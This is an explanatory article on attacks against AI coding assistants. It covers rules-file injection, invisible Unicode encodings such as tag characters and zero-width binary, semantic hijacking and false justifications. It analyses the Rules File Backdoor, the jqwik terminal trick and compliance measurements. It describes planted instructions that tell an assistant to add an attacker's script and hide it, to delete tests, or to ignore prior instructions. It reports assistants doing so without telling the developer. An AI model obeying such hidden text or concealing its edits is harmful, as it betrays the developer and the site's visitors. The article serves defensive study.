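# Unicode obfuscation, semantic hijacking and jailbreak narratives against AI coding assistants

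## How coding assistants read text written by strangers

An AI coding assistant is a language model that works inside an editor, a terminal or a code-hosting site, where it writes code and often runs commands. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot are among the best known. Besides the developer's request, such an assistant reads source files, bug reports, documentation and web pages. Strangers wrote much of that text, and some of them wrote it to make the assistant act against the developer.

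Attacks on coding assistants repeatedly use three techniques. *Unicode obfuscation* hides or disguises text with characters that are invisible or look like other characters. *Semantic hijacking* uses readable, plausible wording to change how the assistant interprets the task, and therefore what code it generates. A *jailbreak narrative* is a false story, role or reason that presents a harmful action as legitimate. All three exploit the way an assistant assembles its input.

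### From three words to a running command

When a developer who has just downloaded a project types "refactor this project" (tidy the code without changing what it does), the model always receives other text along with that request. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven assistants and describes each as a model plus a *harness*, the ordinary program around the model that assembles its input, runs the actions it requests and decides which of them need permission. A harness can be small. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built Ark, a working research assistant whose central loop takes 18 lines of Python.

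All the text that the model receives for a task is its *context*. For Codex CLI, the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out what goes in before the model produces anything:

1. a system message, which OpenAI's server supplies;
2. definitions of the tools that the model may request, such as a shell for running commands, a web search, and any outside services the developer has connected;
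3. general instructions for the model, which normally ship with Codex;
4. a note on which folders the shell may write to, whether it may use the network, and when to ask the developer for permission;
5. "user instructions" that Codex collects from several places;
6. a note of the current folder and the type of shell;
7. the developer's message.

Item 5 is the first part of the input that a stranger could have written. The input includes AGENTS.md, according to InfoQ's (2026) summary of Bolin's post. AGENTS.md is a *rules file*, a project file of standing instructions that the assistant loads automatically. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md, and according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* it can read AGENTS.md instead. Plain Markdown files of this kind are the most common way to configure coding assistants for a project, and *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026)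 cites an earlier study that collected 2,303 of them from 1,925 repositories. They mostly contain build commands, test commands and notes on how the code fits together.

Teams share these files through version control with the code, so anyone who can change the repository can change the rules, and a developer who downloads a project gets its rules file too. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that Claude Code passes CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message, after the system prompt. Codex also gives its collected instructions the role "user". A stranger's rules file can therefore reach the model under the same label as the developer's own request.

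Software then converts the whole context into *tokens*, whole numbers that index into the model's fixed vocabulary and typically stand for a word or part of one. It converts the labels that mark who is speaking in the same way. For OpenAI's open-weight models, for instance, a renderer puts the system message, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions into one published format, then converts the result into tokens. The model receives a single long sequence of numbers.

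The model produces new tokens from that row, which form either a final message to the developer or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The model does not run the tool itself. In Bolin's example, it requests the shell tool with a command that prints the project's README file. Codex runs the command, appends the README's text to the context and sends everything back to the model, which then requests the next step. The steps in a refactoring job would roughly be to list the files, open several, edit them, run the tests, read the errors and edit again.

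The model retains nothing between these rounds, so the harness has to resend the material each time. Codex resends the full history until it gets too long and has to be summarized. Ark sends a short status summary and the four most recent steps. Ark averaged 7.1 tool calls on ten small maintenance tasks, and Bolin notes that an assistant could make hundreds in a single turn.

Nearly every call brings in more text, which anyone could have written. An issue (a bug report or request on a code-hosting site) may come from someone with no connection to the project, and whoever runs a website controls its pages. In Claude Code, rules files in subfolders load only when the model reads something in that folder, so new standing instructions can appear partway through a job. Filenames can also carry instructions. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues,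 2026) cites a flaw in the editor Windsurf that let instructions in a filename enter the prompt and cause data to be sent out.

### Why the labels do not hold

SQL injection, an attack on databases, looks similar. An attacker types a database command into a form field, and a carelessly written program passes it to the database as part of its own command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data apart so that the database never executes the data. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that language models have no equivalent protection. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes commands from data.

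Codex ranks role labels in the order system, developer, user, assistant, and vendors train their models to give more weight to the higher ranks. But software does not enforce this weighting, and researchers have measured how weak it can be.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which of five role labels surrounded a passage of web text. They used the same passages with every label, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. If the label determined how the model represented the text, the classifier should have given "user" a probability near zero. Instead, it gave "user" 76 to 88 percent across four models and never gave "tool" more than 20 percent. These models internally represent text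 that sounds like a user's request as a user's request, whatever its label. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest commercial ones.

Newer models ignore many planted commands. Ye and colleagues attribute this to training on familiar attack wording rather than to reliably tracking where text came from. If they are right, a model's good score on known attacks is poor evidence that it will resist attacks worded differently.

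*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data? (2024)* tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Rewriting prompts and fine-tuning did not produce a model that was both reliable at the separation and still useful. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tried to build such a mechanism into the model. It applies a fixed rotation to the embeddings of data tokens (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model), so that the same word is represented differently as data than as an instruction. This improved separation and made models more robust on prompt-injection benchmarks, without a loss of performance.

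That is encouraging, but someone must first decide which text a coding assistant should treat as data. This is easy for a web page but harder for a rules file, which exists to give instructions. Ark's system prompt, for example, contains an explicit instruction to follow workspace instructions as local guidance. Even a perfect separation between instructions and data would not stop a malicious rules file if the harness classified it as instructions.

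### Why permission to run commands matters

A manipulated ordinary chatbot produces bad text that the user can decline to act on, but a coding assistant's output goes to a harness that carries it out. In Claude Code, the model has access to what Anthropic describes as "Any command you could run", including commands that delete files, install packages and open network connections, all with the developer's privileges.

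David C describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. He reasons that a successful injection into a system that calls tools can do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to those tools. A manipulated sentence that would be a nuisance in a system that can only reply can give an attacker control of a server if the system has access to it.

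Harnesses put checks between the model and its actions, and these checks have changed as the products have become more autonomous. Claude Code's manual mode asks the developer before file edits and shell commands. Recent versions start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in automatic mode by default. In this mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones, so the developer no longer reads each command before it runs. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, which limits access to files and the network. The sandbox does not cover tools from outside services that the developer connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections; those tools must enforce their own limits. Claude Code can undo file edits, but not changes a command made to a remote database.

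Two observations by Liu and colleagues suggest that the danger extends beyond what a list of forbidden commands would cover. In one of their tests, planted text told an assistant to look for cloud credentials. The assistant began searching the entire disk, abandoned that as inefficient and tried the home folder. An attacker writing a conventional script would have had to foresee that problem. The researchers also found that switching off terminal access does not fully solve the problem, because an assistant can write the harmful call into a source file that the developer will later run during normal work.

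### Who is attacking whom

The word "attack" covers two quite different situations, and a defence that works in one may be useless in the other.

In an *indirect prompt injection*, a third party attacks a developer by placing instructions in material that the model will read while doing the developer's task. The text that the attacker wants the model to follow is the *planted instruction*. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) formalise this for coding editors in *Your AI, My Shell*. A developer gives the assistant a task, along with a codebase *C* and outside resources *R*, such as rules files, copied repositories or connected services. The attacker has no direct access to the developer's machine but can embed a payload in *R*. The attack succeeds if the assistant runs an unauthorised terminal command while completing the task. For their tests, the researchers also assume that the developer lets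 the assistant run commands without confirmation, which makes large automated trials possible and, they argue, matches common practice.

This definition of success counts only terminal commands. It would miss a planted instruction that makes the assistant write subtly insecure code but run nothing. Much of semantic hijacking goes uncounted for the same reason, so a success rate for commands is a poor measure of it.

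In the other situation, the attacker is the person giving the task, who wants something the model was trained to refuse, such as working malware. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do something it should refuse under its training or policy. Jailbreaks overlap with *direct prompt injection*, in which the user's message tries to override the instructions of whoever runs the service. Some jailbreaks do this by imitating a system message. Others tell the model a story without trying to bypass the hierarchy of roles.

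Asking a human to approve each command can protect a developer from a planted instruction. It does nothing against a jailbreak, because the person approving the commands is the attacker. He can already run any command on that machine, but he needs the assistant to write code that he will use against other people. Refusal training is the main obstacle for a malicious user, but it helps a deceived developer only when the planted instruction looks harmful, and a request to add a dependency or relax a check looks like ordinary programming.

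### Where the three techniques act

Unicode obfuscation affects what a human reviewer sees. A computer stores text as numbered characters, some of which have no visible shape on screen. A reviewer sees only the shapes, while the harness passes the characters to the model. Text made of ordinary characters can also be hidden from a reviewer. HTML comments, for example, don't appear when a website displays a formatted page. Claude Code strips block-level HTML comments from CLAUDE.md when it loads the file, but they reach the model if it later opens the file with its ordinary reading tool.

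Semantic hijacking influences what the model takes its task to be, using visible sentences that a reviewer could read and approve. An instruction like "Refactor this project" leaves many details open, and the model can legitimately use the project's conventions to settle them. An attacker who writes a convention can therefore decide some of those details.

A jailbreak narrative influences whether the model accepts a task it has been given. A malicious user may claim to be a teacher preparing an exercise, or an attacker may write in a planted instruction that the security team has already signed off. In the second case, the story is meant to deceive the model and perhaps the reviewer as well.

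A single short text can combine Unicode obfuscation, semantic hijacking and a jailbreak narrative. Suppose a project that displays a library's opening hours has a rules file with one visible line, which sets four-space indentation. Invisible characters after that line spell out a second instruction, which says that every new file should open with a comment about teapots because this is the project's header convention, approved by the documentation team in March. The project has no documentation team. A reviewer sees only the indentation rule, but the model also receives the second instruction if it can decode the hidden characters. Because the instruction is presented as a header convention, it fits naturally into a refactoring job. The invented approval gives the model a reason to comply. The model hardly needs one to add a comment about teapots, so the approval would matter only for a request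 it might otherwise decline. In 2025, the security company Pillar Security described a similar rules file with a malicious purpose.

Any one of these parts can fail while the others still work. If the model cannot decode the hidden characters, the attack has no effect. If the developer's editor displays them, the text is no longer hidden, but it looks like an ordinary sentence about file headers, and a hurried reviewer may well leave it in.

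## The 2025 rules-file attack that combined the three techniques

On 18 March 2025 the company Pillar Security published an attack that combines hidden text, a planted instruction about code and a false justification in a single rules file. It named the attack the "Rules File Backdoor" and demonstrated it on Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The names of the three techniques come from its write-up, Karliner (2025), *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, which calls them "Unicode Obfuscation", "Semantic Hijacking" and "Jailbreak Storytelling".

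### From a harmless rule to an added script

Cursor keeps a project's rules in a folder called .cursor/rules. Pillar's researchers wrote a rules file that looks harmless on screen. Its visible text told the assistant to follow HTML5 best practices, according to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*. Invisible characters in the same file held a longer message that told the assistant to add an outside script to the end of every file, claimed that the script was company policy and necessary to secure the project, and ordered the assistant not to mention the script in its replies.

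The researchers then switched Cursor to agent mode, in which it creates and edits files itself, and asked for a simple HTML page. The page included a script tag pointing to an attacker-controlled site, but Cursor's reply did not mention the tag. A second video shows the same sequence in GitHub Copilot, which takes its standing instructions from a file called copilot-instructions.md.

A script tag like this one contains little more than a web address. Each visitor's browser fetches whatever program is at that address when the page opens, so an attacker can serve a harmless program while the developer is testing and replace it later. The main victims would be visitors to the finished site. Nothing has to run on the developer's machine, so the command-counting test in *Your AI, My Shell* would have recorded this attack as a failure. Permission prompts might not have stopped it either, because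 by default, according to Cursor's *Agent Security*, terminal commands need the developer's approval but edits to ordinary project files do not.

The script tag sits in plain text in the generated page, where anyone who reads the source can see it, so Karliner's claim that the attack "remains undetected during both generation and review phases" is too strong. Karliner's own advice to defenders includes looking for unexpected references to outside resources. The attack hides the instruction to add the tag and keeps the addition out of the assistant's summary. A developer would probably still spot the tag in a thirty-line page, but one who relies on the summary could easily miss it in a change that touches forty files.

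### Matching the parts to the three techniques

The three labels come from two lists, and some fit the demonstration better than others. "Unicode Obfuscation" and "Semantic Hijacking" are in a list of the attack's mechanisms, alongside "Contextual Manipulation" and "Cross-Agent Vulnerability". "Jailbreak Storytelling" is in a separate breakdown of the hidden message.

Of the three techniques, Unicode obfuscation fits the attack best, since the whole message was invisible. Karliner names zero-width joiners, bidirectional markers (which switch the direction of text for languages such as Arabic) and "other invisible characters", while the post's reference list points to tag characters. These encode text in different ways, and a model that can read one may not be able to read another, so the list is a poor guide to what a given model would decode. In the reference list, after the title of a linked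 article on hidden text, invisible tag characters encode an instruction for any model reading the page to print some emoji and a joke about getting hacked. Karliner may have copied it along with the title without noticing. A hidden instruction could spread from one rules file to another the same way.

The jailbreak narrative is the claim that security and company policy require the script. Karliner says its purpose was to evade the model's ethical constraints. There was probably little to evade, since developers routinely add outside scripts to web pages for analytics or payment forms, and a model has little reason to refuse. The narrative was also part of an indirect prompt injection, because the person typing the request was innocent.

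Of the three techniques, semantic hijacking is the hardest to identify in the demonstration. Karliner defines it as using subtle language to redirect code generation "toward vulnerable implementations", but the instruction to add a script to every file is blunt. The closest match is the instruction's placement in a file about good HTML practice, where another requirement for HTML files seems to belong. Semantic hijacking is also hard to distinguish from "Contextual Manipulation", which Karliner defines as embedding instructions that look legitimate but change what the assistant writes.

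The post's list of further dangers, none of which Pillar demonstrated, has better examples. A rule could make the assistant prefer weak cryptographic algorithms, build a subtle bypass into a login check or switch off input validation in certain places. It could also be worded as debugging advice and lead the assistant to add code that leaks passwords and API keys.

The instruction to keep quiet about the script is not one of the three techniques, but it may have mattered as much as any of them. Without it, the assistant might have immediately told the developer about the script.

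### Why one file keeps working

A rule can return with every new session, whereas an instruction planted in a web page normally lasts only for the task that brought it in. According to Cursor's *Rules*, Cursor places the contents of an applicable rule at the start of the model's context. The same page describes rules as "system-level instructions". A poisoned rule also reaches every team member through version control.

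The rule's settings determine how often it takes effect. A rule marked "Always Apply" enters every chat session. Other rules load only when the assistant works on matching files, when it selects the rule as relevant based on a description, or when the developer mentions the rule by name. Karliner's claim that a poisoned file affects all future code generation therefore holds for "Always Apply" rules but only partly for the others. Rules also have no effect on Cursor's autocomplete feature.

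Copilot's repository-wide instructions file applies to every request in the repository as soon as someone saves it, and GitHub's documentation lists the feature as on by default. The instructions don't appear in the chat view, but the list of references under a reply shows that Copilot used the file.

The attack can also survive in *forks*, which are separate copies of a repository under someone else's control. A fork includes the rules file, and if the original project deletes the file, the fork keeps it until its owner merges the deletion. Deleting the rule doesn't remove the script tags from pages the assistant has already written. Karliner lists three ways a poisoned file could get into a project: "helpful" rules shared on forums, contributions to popular open-source projects, and starter templates. Cursor can also import rules from any GitHub repository the developer can access.

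The best available data on whether anyone would notice and remove a bad rule concern .cursorrules, Cursor's older single-file format. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) covers 12,110 of these files from 11,427 public repositories. Among them, 67.3 percent never changed after creation, and 95.8 percent had only one contributor. Of the commits (recorded sets of changes) that added a .cursorrules file, 60.7 percent touched more than ten files, so a reviewer would have had many other files to look at.

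These figures support Pillar's claim about persistence better than its claim about spread through teams. In Sun and colleagues' sample, 68.5 percent of the repositories had a single maintainer and many looked like toy projects, so there was often no team for the rule to spread to. Private company repositories may be quite different. A file can also stay unchanged because someone read it and found nothing wrong.

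### Who was responsible

According to Karliner's timeline, Pillar reported the attack to Cursor on 26 February 2025, and Cursor replied the next day that it was investigating. On 6 March Cursor concluded that the risk was the users' responsibility. Pillar sent more detail and another demonstration on 7 March, but Cursor repeated on 8 March that this was not a vulnerability on its side. Pillar reported it to GitHub on 12 March, and GitHub answered the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. These are Pillar's paraphrases, though SC Media reports the same two positions.

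The vendors had a point, because a rules file is supposed to change what the assistant writes, no vendor can vouch for every file a developer downloads, and the added script was visible. But a developer can't take responsibility for a rule whose decisive part is invisible. GitHub's answer was the weaker of the two, because GitHub also runs the site where people review such files, and Karliner found that its approval process for proposed changes did not show the hidden characters.

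Seven weeks later, on 1 May 2025, GitHub announced a warning for files on its site that contain hidden Unicode text (GitHub, 2025). It said such text could be misread "especially by AI" and linked to Pillar's report. The warning extended one for bidirectional text that GitHub had shown since October 2021. GitHub recommends opening a flagged file in an editor such as Visual Studio Code, which highlights hidden characters by default.

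By November 2025, GitHub had moved further away from leaving the matter to users. *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure as possible* (Zhade, 2025) sets out rules for the agents that run on GitHub's own servers. The first is that all context must be visible, so GitHub shows which files the context comes from and tries to remove invisible or masked text before the agent receives it. However, GitHub's documentation for the Copilot cloud agent describes filtering issues and comments and does not mention instruction files. The rules for hosted agents also don't establish whether Copilot filters anything in a developer's own editor.

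Cursor's later changes address related problems. Liu and colleagues cite CVE-2025-61592, a flaw in versions up to 1.7. Cursor loaded project rules automatically, which, combined with permissive settings, could let an attacker run commands remotely. The CVE therefore covers malicious rules files that lead to commands being run, although Cursor had declined to classify Pillar's case, in which the rules file led to bad code, as a vulnerability.

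Cursor now also offers large customers "hooks", which let their own software inspect a file before the assistant reads it, according to Cursor's *LLM safety and controls*. A hook could catch hidden characters if the customer supplies a check for them. For everyone else, Cursor recommends opening untrusted repositories in a basic text editor. Its workspace trust feature can open a new project in a restricted mode, but it is off by default and that mode breaks the AI features. Cursor's security page offers no advice on hidden characters. Developers still have to decide which projects are safe, much as they did in March 2025.

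### How much two demonstrations can establish

Pillar showed in early 2025 that the attack could work on two widely used products. How reliably it worked is unknown, because Karliner reports neither the number of attempts nor the success rate. The write-up also names the products but not the models behind them. One recorded success is consistent with an assistant that complies every time or one that complies once in twenty attempts. Success on two products suggests a shared weakness, but it gives little support to Karliner's suggestion of a "systemic vulnerability".

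Pillar also did not test the parts separately. The researchers could have run the same rule with its message in visible text, then without the appeal to company policy, then without the order to keep quiet. If the assistant had added the script just as often without the appeal to policy, the jailbreak narrative would have contributed nothing. If it had complied more often with visible text, the hidden characters would have made the attack less reliable in exchange for concealment. Without such comparisons, nobody can tell from this case which of the three techniques a defender should worry about most.

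Pillar also had a product to sell, and its write-up promotes the company's own scanner for rules files. Its press release, Pillar Security (2025), calls the company "a pioneering company in AI security" and warns of risks to millions of developers. To support the claim of scale, Karliner cites a 2024 GitHub survey, reporting that 97 percent of enterprise developers "are using" AI coding tools. According to SC Media, that was the share of respondents who said they had used them at all. Neither version shows how many developers install rules written by strangers, which is the number that matters here.

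*GitHub Copilot Custom Instructions and Risks*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, also supports Pillar's account of the basic mechanism. It shows Copilot adding the text of its instructions file to a request and responding accordingly. This confirms that the file can steer the assistant, but the post doesn't measure how often hidden text would do so.

Later catalogues classify the attack differently. OECD's *Invisible 'Rules File Backdoor' Threatens AI Code Assistants* (2025), an AI-generated entry, classes it as an "AI Incident" in which harm was "direct and realized". Karliner reports only demonstrations by researchers and no victims, so PromptRiskDB's *Rules File Backdoor* is more accurate in labelling the case an exercise.

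## Invisible Unicode characters and whether models act on them

The invisible characters Pillar lists for the Rules File Backdoor have unrelated purposes in the Unicode standard. Some can carry a message to a model, while others only disguise visible text.

Unicode gives each character a number called a *code point*, written in hexadecimal (base 16) after "U+". Capital R, for example, is U+0052. Some code points have no shape because they only adjust the text around them. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested the 235 code points in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. Of these, 130 were invisible. Another browser or editor might display some of the 130, because each program decides what to draw for a code point.

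### Characters that can carry a message

The most direct method uses *tag characters*, a block of code points starting at U+E0000 that mirrors ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation. An attacker adds E0000 to a letter's code point to get its invisible counterpart, so R becomes U+E0052. The official names also mirror ASCII, as in "TAG LATIN SMALL LETTER G", which appears in a decoded string in Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*. Tag characters were first used to label the language of a passage, and later in some emoji. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* quotes the Unicode rule that makes them useful to an attacker: software that doesn't support tags displays them as nothing and leaves the neighbouring text alone.

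Researchers call hiding text this way *ASCII smuggling*. According to Cisco's *understanding and mitigating unicode tag prompt injection*, the security researcher Riley Goodside first publicly demonstrated it as an attack on language models on 11 January 2024. He pasted text with hidden instructions into ChatGPT, which responded by calling its image generator. Models can also write tag characters, so an attacker can use the characters to leak private data, for instance inside a link. In a benign use of the technique, *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) puts tag characters in assignment briefs to help teachers detect answers that students copied from a chatbot.

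*Zero-width characters* have ordinary uses, such as marking where a long word may break or keeping two Persian letters from joining. None of them represents a letter, but an attacker can encode a message by using one as the binary digit 0 and another as 1. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) uses the zero-width space (U+200B) for 0 and the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) for 1. The letter R, which is 01010010 in eight-bit ASCII, becomes eight invisible characters. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* does the same with an invisible multiplication sign and an invisible plus sign.

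*Variation selectors* normally set the style of the character before them, for example making a tick appear as a coloured emoji instead of a plain symbol. After an ordinary letter they have no visible effect. Unicode has 256 of them, one for each possible byte value, so a sequence of them can encode any text or file. Embrace The Red credits Paul Butler with this method.

Graves's example message, "Reply VIOLET", has 12 characters including the space. It takes 96 invisible characters (12 × 8) in zero-width binary and 12 in tag characters. Variation selectors would also take 12, one per byte. A larger alphabet shortens the binary version. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) uses an alphabet of four invisible characters, each worth two bits, which would reduce the 96 characters to 48.

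### Characters that disguise visible text

*Bidirectional controls*, the direction markers on Pillar's list, change the order in which a program displays the characters around them, but not the stored order. They don't represent letters themselves. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (Wen, Zhu and Chen, 2024) gives the example of a JavaScript program whose stored filename ends in .js but whose displayed filename ends in .png, like a picture's.

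Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson applied this to source code in an attack called *Trojan Source*. A reviewer reads the code in its displayed order, but the compiler, which translates it into a form a computer can run, reads it in stored order. A line can therefore look like part of a comment, which the compiler would skip, when it is actually executable code. The attack was meant to deceive human reviewers and did not require a language model.

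*Look-alike letters*, or homoglyphs, look the same but have different code points, as the Latin and Cyrillic letters for "a" do in common fonts. If two variable names differ only in this letter, a reviewer can't tell them apart, but a program treats them as different variables. Look-alikes mostly serve as a disguise, but they can also carry a message. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* encodes one bit in each replaceable letter by either keeping it Latin or making it Cyrillic. "Reply VIOLET" would need a visible passage with at least 96 replaceable letters, so the method suits a long document better than a one-line rule.

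Microsoft researchers Kochavi and Wolstencroft reported in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (September 2026) that attackers now also use the message-carrying characters to obscure words from email filters. Attackers don't need to encode a message to do this, because one invisible character in the middle of a word can be enough to stop a simple search from matching it.

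### Hidden program code and hidden terminal output

GlassWorm, malware that Koi Security found in code editor extensions and described in October 2025, also uses invisible characters and is easy to confuse with an attack on a coding assistant. Its invisible characters hold program code, which ordinary code in the same extension decodes and runs without involving a language model. This decoder works every time the extension runs, whereas an instruction planted in tag characters works only if a model decodes it and then complies. However, GlassWorm must include a decoder that a reviewer can see, while text addressed to a model needs no decoder in the file.

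Attackers can also hide text in terminal output. Programs send terminals *ANSI escape sequences*, short codes that change the text colour, move the cursor or erase a line. If a program prints a sentence and immediately erases it, the sentence disappears from the developer's screen but stays in the raw output that a coding assistant captures.

Jacobs reports in *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents* that version 1.10.0 of the Java testing library jqwik printed an instruction for AI agents to delete the project's jqwik tests and code. It used escape sequences to hide the instruction from anyone watching the terminal. Ramon Batllet, the developer who raised the alarm, said that Claude had identified the instruction and ignored it. Jqwik's developer, Johannes Link, a critic of generative AI, then described the behaviour in the release notes. Because the instruction was in ordinary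 letters, a model didn't need to decode it, and a filter that checks only for tag or zero-width characters would have missed it.

### Receiving, decoding and following hidden text

Hidden text in a file can direct a coding assistant only if the model receives the characters, decodes them and follows the instructions they spell out.

Models usually receive invisible Unicode characters, because a tokenizer (the software that converts text into tokens) doesn't drop a character just because it has no visible shape. If the tokenizer's vocabulary has no entry for a rare character, it typically splits the character into bytes, each of which has an entry. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this for variation selectors. GPT-4's tokenizer turned 92 percent of them into four tokens each, and Llama 3.1's turned 91 percent into three. A string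 of invisible characters can therefore use more tokens than the visible sentence beside it.

Decoding is harder, and the difficulty depends heavily on the encoding. Tag characters preserve the spelling letter by letter. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode, the tag versions of all the letters share their first three bytes, and only the fourth varies. A model trained on enough of them could learn the pattern much as it learns another alphabet, and Embrace The Red suspects that training data did contain them. Zero-width binary is much harder to decode. To read "Reply VIOLET", the model has to split a row of 96 characters, made up of only two kinds, into groups of eight, convert each group into a number and find the matching letter. A short program does this without error, which is probably why a tool for running code makes such a difference in tests.

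*Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*, a post on the blog Embrace The Red, describes testing two models in the same editor with a file that looked empty but contained instructions in Unicode tag characters. As far as Johann Rehberger could tell, Windsurf's own SWE-1 model detected the characters but could not interpret them as instructions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 interpreted them and called a web tool as instructed.

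### How often models complied in Reverse CAPTCHA

The most systematic test of hidden messages is Graves's *Reverse CAPTCHA*, from March 2026. It uses 30 trivia questions. Between the first and second words of each question, Graves inserted an invisible order to reply with a particular wrong answer. A model complied if its output contained the hidden answer and not the correct one. Each question appeared in zero-width binary and in tag characters, at four hint levels:

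1. no hint;
2. a system prompt that named the code points and said that they encoded a hidden instruction;
3. a system prompt with the complete decoding rules;
4. the complete rules again, with the hidden order reworded to begin by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions.

Five models were tested under all of these conditions, with and without a tool for running Python code. Most combinations of model, tool setting, encoding and hint level had about 90 runs. The experiment produced 8,308 graded outputs, including answers to control questions that contained no hidden text.

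| Model | Complied, no code tool | Complied, with code tool | Zero-width binary | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |

The last two columns combine runs with and without the tool. (A later ranking in the paper carries the label "tools ON" but gives much lower rates, such as 25.0 percent for Haiku. Those rates are close to averages over both tool settings, so the label is probably a mistake.)

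The code tool raised compliance for every model. A model with the tool can write a few lines of code that subtract E0000 from each code point or turn the bits back into letters, and the compliant answers typically contained code like this. Coding assistants nearly always have such a tool, so the column without one is weak evidence of how they behave.

However, the rates in the table are averages over eight conditions, six of which included a hint. Without a hint or a tool, no model complied in more than 1.1 percent of runs. With the tool but no hint, rates ranged from 0 to 11 percent. With the tool and a hint giving either the code points or the full rules, Opus followed the instructions hidden in tag characters every time, and GPT-5.2 followed those in zero-width binary in 69 to 70 percent of runs. The high rates measure whether a model can decode hidden text once told to look for it. An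 attacker who can only place text in a file, whom Graves calls "passive", would get compliance closer to the rates without a hint.

GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions encoded in tag characters, even when it had the Python tool and the decoding rules. Graves proposes that OpenAI's tokenizers merge tag characters while keeping zero-width characters distinct, and that Anthropic's do the reverse. A simpler explanation may be that OpenAI's servers removed the tag characters, leaving GPT-5.2 nothing to decode or pass to the tool. Graves ran all the tests through the companies' APIs, and Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI generally deals with tag characters in the model or the API. The experiment can't show whether GPT-5.2 was unable to read the tag characters or never received them.

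Starting the hidden order with a command to ignore previous instructions made some models less likely to comply and others more likely. Compliance fell from 32.0 to 23.9 percent for Opus and from 11.8 to 6.1 percent for GPT-5.2, but rose from 43.7 to 59.6 percent for Sonnet and from 0.3 to 2.7 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Haiku's change could be due to chance. Graves suggests that Opus and GPT-5.2 were trained against such language, which would fit Ye and colleagues' suspicion that models learn to resist familiar attack phrases.

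The comparison is uneven, though, because the aggressive wording always came with the full decoding rules, while the figures for the plain wording appear to cover all three hint levels, including the one with no hint. Better hints alone could have produced Sonnet's rise. The falls for Opus and GPT-5.2 are more convincing because they happened despite the better hints.

Two features of the design limit how much developers can learn from the study. The hidden order was inside the user's own question, which a model has more reason to trust than a file it opens while working, and it asked for nothing worse than a wrong trivia answer. The automatic grading was also rough. Its word matching sometimes failed on long answers, which partly explains why graded accuracy on control questions ranged from 62 to 90 percent. Small differences between models may therefore mean little.

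### Planted text in working coding assistants

The near-zero rates without hints fit poorly with what has happened in actual products. In August 2025, Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* described a test on Google's coding agent, Jules. The visible text of a GitHub issue contained a request to add a comment in the main function, and the invisible Tag characters after it contained instructions to add another function, then compile and run the code. Jules did all of it in one go. The system approved Jules's plan automatically, but the plan listed the hidden steps in readable form, so a developer who read it would have had a chance to stop Jules.

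Rehberger had reported the underlying behaviour of Gemini models to Google in February 2024, when the models were less able to read tag characters. He writes that with Gemini 2.5 they began to follow instructions written in these characters often, but not every time.

Trend Micro, a security company, tested older models with Goodside's technique, using NVIDIA's Garak, a toolkit for probing language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the hidden text in 87.5 percent of attempts, a revised version in 56.25 percent, Claude 3 Opus in 12.5 percent and Mixtral in 3.12 percent. The company published these figures to promote a filter it sells. All the percentages are multiples of 1/32, so there may have been only 32 attempts per model.

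Several things could explain the gap between 87.5 percent and 1.1 percent. The models differ, and Anthropic may have trained the later ones to be more careful. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, the hidden instruction also competed with a visible question that had an obvious answer, and an output that gave both answers counted only as partial. In the Jules issue, by contrast, the hidden steps extended the visible request, and the agent could carry out both. Nobody seems to have run the same models through both kinds of test, so it is unknown how much each difference matters. The demonstrations are also selected successes, with no count of failures.

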